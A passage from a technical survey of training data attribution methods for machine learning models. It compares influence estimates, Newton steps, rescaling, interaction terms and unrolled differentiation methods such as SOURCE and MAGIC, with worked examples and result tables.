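Even if every example has a tiny leverage, removing a large group lowers the total curvature. A random group of k examples contains about k/n of the curvature in each direction, so H_rem is approximately (1 − k/n)H_sum. Inverting it multiplies the estimate by n/(n − k). Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, therefore propose a doubly rescaled estimate:

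n/(n − k) × the sum of influence estimate / (1 − h) over the removed examples.

The extra factor matters when the group is large and the leverages are small. In one experiment, they trained logistic regression on 65,536 examples with 512 Gaussian features. The average leverage is about 0.008, so the first rescaling changes the estimate by less than 1%. Removing a tenth of the data gives a second factor of 1.11. For random groups, both in this experiment and on IMDB, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two, especially when the groups were large.

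The second factor can do harm if the group isn't random. Here are the estimated changes for the two small examples:

| Removed examples | Influence | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), five-point regression | −0.5 | −1 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Four points at (1, 0), five-point regression | +0.5 | +0.571 | +2.857 | +1 | +1 |
| 40 positives, intercept-only logistic regression | −0.5 | −0.505 | −0.842 | −0.833 | −0.693 |

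The four points are 80% of the data but supply only half the curvature, so multiplying by 5 is far too much. For a single deletion, the rescaled estimate already equals the Newton step, and the extra factor of n/(n − 1) only adds error, though negligibly in a large dataset. In the logistic regression, the removed examples all have the same label but have the same curvature as the rest, so the factor works almost as it would for a random group.

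The second factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it can't improve a ranking of equal-sized groups. LDS uses equal-sized subsets, so the rescaled and doubly rescaled estimates would have the same LDS. The first rescaling can change LDS because it changes the examples' relative scores.

### Error rates for logistic regression

Earlier theory did not explain well why Newton steps are so much more accurate than influence estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) derive how the errors scale, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for logistic regression with independent Gaussian features when n is much larger than both k² and d². The Newton error is the distance between the weights estimated by the Newton step and the retrained weights, and the Newton–influence gap is the distance between the weights given by the two estimates.

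| Quantity | Average over random groups | Worst group of size k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton error | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Newton–influence gap | (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n² | (k² + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n² |

These are matching upper and lower bounds, so they describe how the errors actually grow. For d = 100 and k = 1, the average Newton error is 100/n² and the gap is (10 + 1,000)/n², about ten times as large. By the triangle inequality, the influence estimate's error is between about 9 and 11 times the Newton error.

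The advantage varies with the size of the group. For d = 100, the gap divided by the Newton error is:

| Removed examples, k | Random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 2,500 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

For random groups, the Newton step has a clear advantage when k is much smaller or much larger than d. When k is close to d, which estimate is better depends on constants that the rates omit. For the worst groups, the rates guarantee the Newton step an advantage only when k is well below d.

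Dividing by the size of the change shows how much these errors matter. The Newton step for a random group has length about √(kd)/n, so the relative Newton error is about √(kd)/n and the relative gap is about (k + d)/n. With d = 100, k = 1 and n = 100,000, these are about 0.01% and 0.1%. Both estimates are very accurate, and a tenfold improvement would rarely matter in practice.

The first rescaling removes the d/n part of the relative gap, which is the average leverage, and the second removes the k/n part, which is the group's share of the data. After both rescalings, the average distance to the Newton step is at most of order kd/n², the same order as the Newton step's own error. For the worst groups, the first rescaling alone reaches the Newton step's order of accuracy.

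Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the average rates hold even when k and d are a constant fraction of n. They expect an extra term of k²d^{3/2}/n³ in the Newton error for the worst groups, because an adversary could choose deletions that move the weights toward a single unusual example.

### Requiring convexity only near the estimate

Older error bounds for Newton steps require the training loss to have some positive minimum curvature everywhere, or at least in a region that contains the retrained weights. Logistic regression without weight decay has no such minimum, because its curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. Adding weight decay of strength λ provides one, but the older bounds then grow as 1/λ³, and λ is usually small.

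Rubinstein and Hopkins need a condition only near the Newton step estimate. In its simplest form, the condition involves three numbers:

- Within a distance r of the Newton step estimate, the loss on the remaining data has a curvature of at least 1/C in every direction.
- Between θ̂ and the Newton step estimate, the change in H_rem, multiplied by the Newton step, never has a length above B.
- B·C is less than r.

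The loss on the remaining data then has a local minimum within B·C of the Newton step estimate. B bounds the gradient remaining after the step, and the minimum curvature bounds how far the local minimum can be from the estimate, given that gradient. If the loss is convex, this local minimum is the retrained model.

The condition holds for the logistic regression with 40 positives removed. The curvature of the remaining loss rises from 9.6 to 13.9 over the step of 0.833, so B is 3.59. With r = 0.3, the lowest curvature near the estimate is 12.6, so B·C is 0.286, just below r. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.286, and the actual error is 0.140.

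### As many features as examples

The 2026 error rates assume far more examples than features. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) studies single deletions when n and d grow in proportion, again with Gaussian features and a convex loss but with weight decay. Here, a deletion changes the weights by a distance of order 1/√n, and a formula that uses the Hessian of the remaining data predicts the change with an error of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Cui evaluates that Hessian at the retrained weights, so the formula isn't quite a Newton step estimate, but the result confirms that the relevant curvature is that of the remaining data.

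The formula also explains more precisely why the rankings stay accurate even when the estimates are too small. With squared error, all the examples have nearly the same leverage. If there are twice as many examples as features and almost no weight decay, that leverage is about 0.5, so every influence estimate is about half the true change and the ranking is nearly perfect. More data doesn't fix the underestimation if the number of features grows at the same rate.

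For logistic regression, the leverage also depends on ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is highest when the model is unsure. Influence estimates therefore underestimate the effects of examples near the decision boundary the most. Cui finds, both in theory and in simulations with n = 2d, that these examples also tend to have the largest effects on the weights. The error would then mostly shrink the largest estimated effects rather than change the order of the examples.

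### What carries over to neural networks

Rescaling is easy to apply to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers stay fixed, because the last layer is then a linear model. Most of the experiments with real data use this setup. Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question, and both papers by Rubinstein and Hopkins test only logistic regression, so these results don't show how well rescaled estimates would predict the results of retraining a whole network.

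Computing the rescaling is also harder for a whole network. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest the Sherman–Morrison formula for ReLU networks, but the outputs of such a network are piecewise linear only in the weights of one layer at a time. The formula does work for the Gauss-Newton matrix, where an example's contribution has a rank no higher than its number of outputs. This is manageable for a classifier with ten classes, but a training text for a language model has a set of outputs for every token, so its contribution can have a very high rank.

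With the full Hessian, a Newton step can also go in the wrong direction. In the earlier non-convex example, removing the group leaves a curvature of −0.004, so the Newton step moves toward a maximum. The local-convexity theorem excludes this case by assumption. When the theorem applies to a non-convex loss, it proves only that a nearby minimum exists, and retraining may end somewhere else.

The larger problem is that a Newton step corrects only linearization error, which was a small part of the disagreement that Bae and colleagues measured for single deletions. In the two-weight model, a damped Newton step misses the effect of cold-start retraining, as the series does, because the deleted example's gradient is zero.

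The curvature correction in *Groups Don't Move as One* improved predictions of the PBRF for larger groups, so Newton steps and rescaling might also help predict it. Whether they would improve agreement with cold-start retraining depends on how much of the error comes from lost curvature. The series correction by Basu and colleagues also includes the group's curvature, but it did not produce good agreement in their network.

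## Second-order terms in the test loss

Even when a Newton step gives the exact change in the weights, the predicted test loss can be wrong. Influence estimates also approximate the test loss f as a linear function of the weights, although f usually curves upward near the trained weights. Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate of the weight change and add a quadratic term to the approximation of f.

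### A sum over pairs

Let gᵢ be the loss gradient of training example i at the trained weights, and let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ. Removing a group shifts the weights by approximately δ = (1/n) Σ uᵢ, with the sum taken over the removed examples. Putting this into ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ, where H_f is the Hessian of the test loss, gives

estimated change in test loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/(2n²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j), with κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ.

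The first sum is the ordinary group estimate. The double sum is the interaction term, which covers every ordered pair of removed examples, including each example paired with itself. A group of m examples has m of these self-pairs and m(m − 1) other pairs. Because of the self-pairs, the correction applies even when only one example is removed.

Near-duplicates show why the other pairs matter. Suppose the test loss is ½θ², the trained weight is θ = 1, and the training data contain two identical harmful examples. Removing either one lowers θ by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 1. The ordinary estimate for each is −0.5. Adding the two estimates counts the same improvement twice and gives −1 for the pair, but the loss is only 0.5 to begin with, so it can't fall by 1.

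The self-pairs add 0.125 for each example, which gives the correct change of −0.375 for removing either one alone. The cross-pairs add another 0.25, which gives the correct total of −0.5 for removing both. For helpful duplicates, the ordinary sum underestimates the effect instead. If removing each one raises θ by 0.5, the ordinary sum gives an increase of 1 in the loss, but the true increase is 1.5.

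For two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that κ is the product of three factors:

κ(a, b) = (ŷₐ − yₐ)(ŷ_b − y_b) · xₐᵀM x_b, where M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹.

The first two factors are the prediction errors on the two examples, and the third measures how similar their features are. Two similar examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, so κ is positive and the examples are partly redundant. If their labels differ, κ is negative, because the two examples pull the weights in opposite directions. A version of the formula for deep classifiers replaces the features with derivatives of the network's outputs. In logistic regression, an MLP and a ResNet-9, average κ was lowest between different classes that look alike and highest between examples of the same class.

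### The part that the interaction term leaves out

The interaction term isn't the whole second-order effect of removal. Write θ′ and θ″ for the first and second derivatives of the response function at ε = 0. Differentiating the test loss twice with respect to the removal weight gives

d²f/dε² = θ′ᵀH_f θ′ + ∇fᵀθ″.

At full removal (ε = −1/n), a Taylor series multiplies this by ½ε² = 1/(2n²). The first part then becomes the interaction term, since θ′ = −Σ uᵢ. The second part comes from the curvature of the response function, which the series in the removal weight corrects for. Heo and colleagues keep only the first part, while Basu and colleagues keep only the second, without its third-derivative term.

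Neither part is negligible in general. If the removed examples push the parameters in similar directions, both parts grow with the square of the group's share of the data. Which part matters more depends on what is being predicted.

The second part vanishes when the gradient of the test loss is zero. This happens when predicting the change in the training loss itself, because its gradient is zero at the trained weights. The ordinary estimate is then zero for every group, and only the quadratic term remains. *Zero-adjusted Birnbaum-Saunders regression model* (2018) describes a measure of this form that Cook used in 1986 to find the reweighting of the data that reduces a model's fit most sharply. In the five-point regression, removing (2, 4) raises the average loss on the original five points by 0.8. The ordinary estimate is 0, and the quadratic term gives only 0.2 because the estimated shift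 is half the true one.

The first part vanishes when the target is linear in the weights, such as a prediction of a linear regression. Duplicates still cause trouble there. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that removing c copies of a point with leverage h changes the prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one copy. This ratio is always greater than c. For the four copies of (1, 0) in the five-point regression, with h = 1/8, it is 7: removing one copy raises θ by 1/7, and removing all four raises it by 1. The interaction term is zero for this target, so it can't correct the error. A group of near-duplicates can therefore break the ordinary sum in two ways, and the interaction term addresses only one of them.

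### Which straight line causes more error

Researchers disagree about whether to improve the approximation of the weight shift or that of the test loss. Sun and colleagues keep the test loss linear because, they argue, the weight shift usually captures the main second-order effects. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for improving the test-loss approximation instead when networks are trained on noisy data.

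Ye and colleagues looked for mislabeled images in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labeling errors. Once the network had fitted the noisy labels, influence estimates detected the errors poorly, both with LiSSA and with TracIn, which uses gradients alone. They conclude that the estimate of the weight change isn't the problem, but that doesn't follow, because both methods could be estimating it badly.

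In their next, more informative experiment, they tuned the network on validation data toward a flat minimum, where the loss stays low even if the weights move a little. The ordinary estimates for correctly labeled images shrank toward zero and detection of wrong labels got worse, while detection with a second-order loss term improved. The formula for the second derivative predicts this when ∇f is close to zero. But the experiment measures how well the scores detect wrong labels, not how well they predict the results of retraining.

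*Groups Don't Move as One* supports correcting the weight shift. One of its methods keeps the test loss linear but accounts for the removed group's curvature in every direction, not only along a few clusters. For random groups containing 30% of a dog-and-fish dataset, this raised the median R² from 0.862 to 0.990. R² measures how closely the predicted changes in loss match the actual ones, including their size. For an MLP on MNIST with 10% of the data removed, R² rose from 0.978 to 0.999, which leaves almost nothing for the curvature of the test loss to explain.

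However, the "actual" changes in that comparison were computed under the PBRF, which penalizes large movements of the weights, and the curvature of the test loss matters less when the weights move little. The groups were also chosen at random. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the gradients in a random group largely cancel, and the group's interaction term grows in proportion to m instead of m². The ordinary estimates already ranked these groups with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98, which left little ranking error to correct.

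A single step of gradient descent isolates the error from treating the test loss as linear in the weights, because the weight change from a set of examples is then exactly the sum of their contributions. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, measured this error for GPT-2. The relative error was generally below 10% with a linear approximation of the loss and below 4% with a quadratic one. Removing a large group of examples and retraining moves the weights much further than one step does, so the linear approximation could be considerably worse in that case.

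### Retraining without groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with cold-start retraining on six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST;
- MLPs on MNIST, FashionMNIST, concrete strength and Parkinson's disease measurements;
- a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

To build each group, they picked a training example at random and added the examples with the most similar model outputs. They built 50 groups for each combination, with 400 examples per group, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. They retrained without each group and measured the change in average loss on held-out data. They inverted the Hessian exactly for logistic regression and used EK-FAC with damping of 0.01 for the networks.

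The ordinary estimates ranked the groups well on MNIST, but their correlation with retraining was near zero in the harder settings. Adding the interaction term gave the highest Spearman correlation in all six settings, with a gain of up to 0.67. Two unrelated rankings of 50 groups would usually have a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gain. TRAK and TracIn, with scores summed over each group, did about as well as the ordinary estimates.

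The series correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable. Adding it to the interaction term either made almost no difference or substantially lowered the correlation. For the MLPs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, raising the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 barely affected the estimates with the interaction term, but it made the series correction noticeably worse on MNIST.

Heo and colleagues attribute the instability to ill-conditioning in the expansion of the response function, where small errors in the inputs can become large errors in the estimate. Applying the inverse Hessian twice can't fully explain the instability, because the interaction term also applies it twice, once for each example in a pair. Another possible cause is EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. With the exact matrix, a group can contribute at most all of the curvature in any direction, which limits the size of the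 series correction. The approximation may underestimate the total curvature, which would let the correction exceed that limit. The experiments don't separate these causes.

### How the test favors the interaction term

Heo and colleagues chose similar examples because sums of influence estimates tend to fail on them. Such examples are also close to the best case for their correction. Examples with similar outputs and the same label have similar prediction errors, so if their features are also similar, nearly every pair has a positive κ and the pairs' contributions add up instead of canceling. The gain of 0.67 therefore shows how much the term can help with clustered data, such as many near-copies of one document, and should not be taken as an estimate for a random subset.

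The ordinary ranking can still be accurate when the removed examples are similar. When Koh and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, the Spearman correlations for logistic regression were at least 0.89.

The choice of target probably matters as well. Heo and colleagues predicted the average loss over the held-out data. If a model generalizes well, that average is nearly flat at the trained weights, as the training loss is, apart from the effect of weight decay. The ordinary estimates are then small, and their order depends on what little gradient remains. The quadratic term doesn't have this problem. Moving away from a minimum in any direction raises the loss, so the term gives a higher score to groups that move the model further. Some of the gain may come from this simple relationship. Ranking the groups by the quadratic term alone would have tested that, but Heo and colleagues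 report it only in combination with the ordinary estimate. For a single badly predicted test example, the gradient is larger, so the quadratic term may matter less.

A related correction also did well in a language model. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) start from a lower bound on how much a set of training examples improves the target loss. The bound replaces H_f with a single number, the highest curvature the loss could have, so the penalty for redundancy depends only on how closely the examples' weight shifts align. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text and compared predicted with actual performance on five benchmarks. GRASP's average Spearman correlation was 0.361, against 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK.

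This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Min and colleagues also changed how they score individual examples and tuned the weights of the penalty terms in separate development experiments. The comparison does suggest that accounting for redundancy is practical, at least in small language models.

### Choosing fine-tuning data for Llama

The same formula can guide data selection. When examples are added instead of removed, the linear term changes sign and the quadratic term doesn't, because it contains the shift twice. Heo and colleagues build a training set one example at a time, always adding the one that gives the lowest estimated test loss when combined with those already chosen. This estimate penalizes examples that closely resemble earlier choices.

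They first tried this with MLPs, choosing from pools of 5,000 images. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the ordinary estimates did worse than random selection because they picked images from only a few classes. With the interaction term, the selected MNIST images were as evenly spread over the classes as a random sample, and the retrained models had a lower test loss than with random selection. Class balance probably explains much of the advantage over the ordinary estimates, but it can't explain the advantage over random selection.

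For each of seven tasks in the larger test, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection and averaged the results over five seeds. The table includes three other selection methods. LESS compares gradient directions, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare text representations. GSM8K contains school math problems, and AQuA contains algebra questions with five answer options.

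| Selection method | Average, seven tasks | GSM8K | AQuA | Average without AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 | 24.65 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary influence estimates | 57.31 | 19.35 | 20.63 | 63.4 |
| LESS | 61.17 | 41.83 | 8.82 | 69.9 |
| RDS+ | 61.09 | 58.44 | 24.65 | 67.2 |
| NV-Embed | 61.82 | 57.97 | 8.43 | 70.7 |
| With interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 | 30.94 | 72.8 |

Adding the interaction term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. The comparison with the ordinary estimates best isolates the term's effect, because the two methods use the same gradients and differ only in that term. Half of the 9.5-point lead over the ordinary estimates comes from GSM8K, where they did exceptionally badly.

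The AQuA scores for LESS and NV-Embed are well below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that fine-tuning disrupted how those models answer as well as their algebra. Without AQuA, the interaction term still has the highest average, but its lead over NV-Embed shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.1.

These results are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, because a selection method can succeed by avoiding redundancy even if it predicts the size of each effect badly. Similarly, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports that models that were better at recovering which groups of data are useful together weren't always better at choosing subsets.

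### Two errors that cancel

The five-point regression shows that a correction can make an estimate worse. When (2, 4) is removed, the ordinary estimate gives the right change in loss at the test point (1, 0), −0.5, but only because two errors cancel. The loss at that point is ½θ², and the influence estimate of the shift in θ is −0.5, so the interaction term is ½ · (−0.5)² = 0.125. Adding this term changes the estimate from −0.5 to −0.375.

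| Estimated shift | Test loss treated as | Change in loss at (1, 0) | Change in loss at (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, −0.5 | Linear | −0.5 | +2 |
| Influence, −0.5 | Quadratic | −0.375 | +2.5 |
| Newton step, −1 | Linear | −1 | +4 |
| Newton step, −1 | Quadratic | −0.5 | +6 |
| Retraining, −1 | Exact | −0.5 | +6 |

At (1, 0), correcting either error alone makes the prediction worse, and correcting both makes it right again. Keeping both parts of the second derivative doesn't help here either, because a second-order series still doesn't capture the whole shift. The loss part adds 0.125 and the response part subtracts 0.25, which brings the prediction to −0.625.

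At the test point (2, 4), removal raises the loss and both errors make the estimate too low, so each correction helps. More generally, when the test loss curves upward and the estimated shift has the right direction but is too short, the interaction term moves the estimate the right way if removal raises the loss. If removal lowers the loss, as it does for harmful training data, the term can remove an error that was offsetting the one from the short shift. Heo and colleagues tested their interaction term with the ordinary shift and with the series correction, but not with a Newton step, and the term combined with a Newton step is the only combination in the table that is right for both test points.

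## Differentiating through the training run

Newton steps, rescaling and the interaction term all correct an estimate made at the final weights, so they don't account for how training reached those weights. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long formula and differentiates through its optimizer steps with respect to an example's weight in the loss.

### The derivative of a run

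Gradient descent with removal weight ε on example z takes the steps

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ [∇R(θₖ) + ε ∇L(z, θₖ)],

where ηₖ is the learning rate at step k. Let Dₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to ε at ε = 0. The initial weights don't depend on ε, so D₀ = 0. Differentiating each step gives

Dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηₖHₖ) Dₖ − ηₖgₖ.

Here Hₖ is the Hessian of the training loss at θₖ, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on z at the same weights. After the last step T, the estimated change from removing z is −D_T/n. If training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian, D approaches −H⁻¹g, which gives the ordinary influence estimate.

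In the five-point regression, suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25. Every point except (2, 4) has y = 0, so θ stays at 0 if that point is removed. The table shows the estimated and true effects of removing (2, 4) when training stops at different times.

| Steps | θ with all five points | Influence estimate | Derivative of the run | Retraining for the same number of steps |
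|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.56 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.784 | −0.608 | −0.608 | −0.784 |
| Convergence | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

After one step, the derivative of the run gives the exact change, while the influence estimate is twice the true change because its formula holds only at convergence. The influence estimate is closer after two steps, but only because it is passing from too large to too small. At convergence, both estimates are half the true change. Differentiating the run thus removes the error from stopping early but not the linearization error.

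### Step size, batch order and stopping time

With random batches of size B, Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch, and the last term is −ηₖ(n/B)gₖ at steps whose batch contains z and zero at all others. Each appearance of z therefore pushes the weights once, and every later step multiplies that push by I − ηH. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 steps shrink a push to 0.5% of its size along a direction with curvature 1 but leave more than 99% of it along a direction with curvature 0.001. So an example from early in training can have a lasting effect along flat directions and almost none along steep ones. The learning rate sets the size of each push and how quickly it fades, and the stopping time determines how long it has to fade.

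The order of the batches matters because each step changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) shows that a step on batch A changes the gradient on batch B by approximately −ηH_B g_A, where η is the learning rate, g_A is the gradient on A, and H_B is the Hessian on B. For example, suppose a model predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², and training starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. A step on the example (x, y) = (2, 4) followed by one on (1, 0) ends at θ = 0.72, while the reverse order ends at θ = 0.8.

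### SOURCE

Computing the derivative by ordinary backpropagation requires the weights from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, which needs only a few saved checkpoints. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and Hessians within each segment as random draws that have a constant mean and are independent from step to step.

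Suppose a segment has K steps, an average learning rate η, an average Hessian H and an average gradient g for example z. Two quantities then describe the segment:

S = exp(−ηKH) and r = (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹g.

The first is the fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment, and the second is the change that z adds during it. With L segments, the estimated effect of removing z is

(1/n) Σ S_L … S_{ℓ+1} r_ℓ,

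summed over the segments ℓ = 1 to L.

With a single segment, SOURCE gives nearly the same estimate as damped influence functions. Along a direction with curvature σ, r multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, which is close to 1/σ in steep directions and to ηK in flat ones. Influence functions with damping λ = 1/(ηK) multiply it by 1/(σ + λ), which has the same two limits and stays within a factor of about 1.3 of SOURCE's multiplier. The length of training therefore sets the damping in SOURCE, which would otherwise have to be tuned.

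The experiments covered small MLPs for regression and images, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, BERT on three text tasks and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. SOURCE used six checkpoints and three segments, with EK-FAC for the curvature. These are the LDS values for an MLP on FashionMNIST, with random subsets containing half of the data:

| Method | One trained model | Average over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
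| Unrolling with every Hessian set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence estimates with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The low score with the Hessians set to zero suggests that it is important to account for how earlier pushes fade. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task with one trained model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with ten.

Some of SOURCE's lead over influence estimates may come from its damping. The influence estimates used damping of 10⁻⁸, which may be too little, given Wang and colleagues' results. SOURCE was effective in these experiments even with a single segment, although three usually did better. A comparison with well-damped influence estimates would show how much the segments themselves add.

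The advantage is easier to attribute to the training path in two other experiments. In one, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with many wrong labels. SOURCE did best, and influence estimates did worse than TracIn. In the other, networks trained on one dataset and then on a second, and the task was to predict the effect of removing data from the first. One of these networks trained on digits rotated by four angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth. SOURCE again scored highest. It can treat the two stages as separate segments, while influence functions have to combine them into one dataset.

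The fraction of data removed affected the scores but mostly didn't change how the methods ranked. For the networks, every method's LDS dropped sharply when only one example was removed, probably because of seed noise. But for linear models trained to the exact optimum, the LDS of influence estimates rose as less data was removed, as expected from a linear approximation.

### Changes of influence during training

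A training example can improve a prediction early in training and worsen it later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. To measure the influence of the dog example, they retrained the network without it and compared the losses on the other items throughout training. Including the dog at first lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals, but raised it once the network began to separate mammals from birds.

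They also left out individual items for short periods. The effect was largest when the period matched the peak in the item's estimated influence.

In Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues tracked the Bayesian influence between types of token. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern started to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other early on but soon interfered. These influences were estimated without retraining, but a separate intervention changed the training itself. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as a model began to learn them sped up the learning more than doing so earlier.

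Lee and colleagues warn that positive and negative effects from different stages can cancel in an unrolled score. The total may still be right for the final model, but it hides the example's role during training. This is more a problem of reporting than of method, because the unrolled derivative is a sum over steps, and researchers can list each stage's contribution separately. However, those contributions measure how each stage affects the final model, while the curves for the dog and the sparrow measure the loss at each moment of training.

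### MAGIC

While SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the initialization and batch order and computes the derivative of that one run exactly. It starts from the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backward through training. At each step, it computes how the test loss depends on the weight given to each example in the batch and on the training state before that step. For optimizers such as Adam, this state includes running averages of past gradients as well as the model's parameters. One backward pass through the run gives the influence of every training example on one test loss.

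Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and measured LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while TRAK and influence estimates with EK-FAC scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, whereas the others had to be rescaled to be plotted on the same axes.

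The test favors MAGIC because retraining with a fixed seed includes effects specific to that seed. TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the batch order, so they could score poorly even if they perfectly predicted the average over seeds. The gap therefore overstates MAGIC's advantage in predicting the average result of training with new seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would also predict this average, but they test only single runs.

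MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute the decline to curvature: the output of the run is not a linear function of the data weights. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured MAGIC again with 300 retrained models per setting:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
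| GPT-2-style model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

If we treat these as Pearson correlations, the linear prediction does not explain about 17% of the variance for the ResNet-9 with 1% removed and 40% with 5% removed. For the fine-tuned language model, the unexplained variance is less than 1% in both cases.

A backward pass can also cover a weighted mixture of test examples. Chen and colleagues use this to approximate the scores for many test examples from fewer passes, but the results are considerably less accurate. With 50 passes for 500 test images, their best method had an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for one pass per image. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same kind of derivative to choose weights for training data, but differentiates through segments of training instead of the full run.

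### Which function is linearized

Like influence estimates, MAGIC is a first-order method that predicts the effect of a group by adding up individual scores. Its accuracy for small random removals shows that the first-order approximation did not cause influence estimates to fail in these networks, so a second-order term in the removal weight could not have fixed them.

Influence estimates and MAGIC differ mainly in the function they linearize. An influence estimate linearizes the response function, which gives the location of a minimum, or the PBRF when the network hasn't converged. MAGIC linearizes the function that retraining evaluates, which maps data weights to the output of a particular run. Bae and colleagues measured a small linearization error for single deletions, which is consistent with the choice of function mattering more than the error from linearizing it.

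However, the choice of function may not explain the whole gap. MAGIC also computes its derivative exactly, while EK-FAC approximates the Hessian. ASTRA doesn't differentiate the run either, but it solves for the inverse-Hessian product more accurately than EK-FAC and had a much higher LDS on a ResNet-9. Comparing MAGIC with an accurately solved influence estimate on the same seeds would separate the two causes.

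Differentiating the training run instead of the response function can also leave a large error. In the earlier two-weight model, each example determines one weight. If training starts from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 1, θ₂ is 0.875 after three steps, and without the second example it would be 0. The influence estimate of this change is −0.125, and higher-order terms for the response function would add nothing to it. The derivative of the run gives −0.375. Adding the run's second-order term gives −0.75, and adding the third-order term gives the exact change, −0.875.

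Longer training makes the predictions worse in this case. After ten steps the true change is −0.999, but the run's first derivative predicts only −0.01, and adding the second-order term brings the prediction only to −0.05. As the model fits the example, small reductions in its weight have less and less effect, although removing it completely still has a large effect. The two-weight model is extreme because no other example determines θ₂. Rare facts in a training set might be closer to this case than ordinary images are.

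### Higher-order derivatives of the run

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) computes higher-order derivatives of the whole training run with respect to the data weights. Storing even the second derivatives for n examples would take n² numbers. Gunn avoids this by changing all the data weights together along a random direction and replacing each number in the training computation with a short polynomial. The coefficients of the final polynomial give the derivatives along that direction. Combining results from many random directions gives an estimate of the effect of deleting any small set of examples, and the test question can be chosen afterwards.

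The experiment used microgpt, a tiny language model, trained for 1,000 steps with one name per step. Gunn deleted the 18 names that contain the letter x and predicted the new loss on the name "max". The linear prediction was inaccurate, and higher-order terms improved it, whether they were computed exactly or estimated from 500 random directions.

The deleted names made up at most about 2% of the training steps, so removing only a small fraction did not guarantee a good linear prediction. Unlike the random subsets in the MAGIC tests, these names had something in common that mattered for the test name. In this respect they resemble the near-duplicates for which sums of influence estimates fail. Gunn therefore objects to adding up individual effects, because the error can be large for related examples and more computation can't reduce it.

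The evidence comes from one deletion in one very small model. Gunn also proves an error bound that holds if the higher-order derivatives shrink fast enough. They did in microgpt, but Gunn did not measure how this changes with model or dataset size. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) also follows the training path, but its formulas are second-order in the step size, so they do not supply the missing terms in the removal weight.

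### Fixed seeds and smooth training

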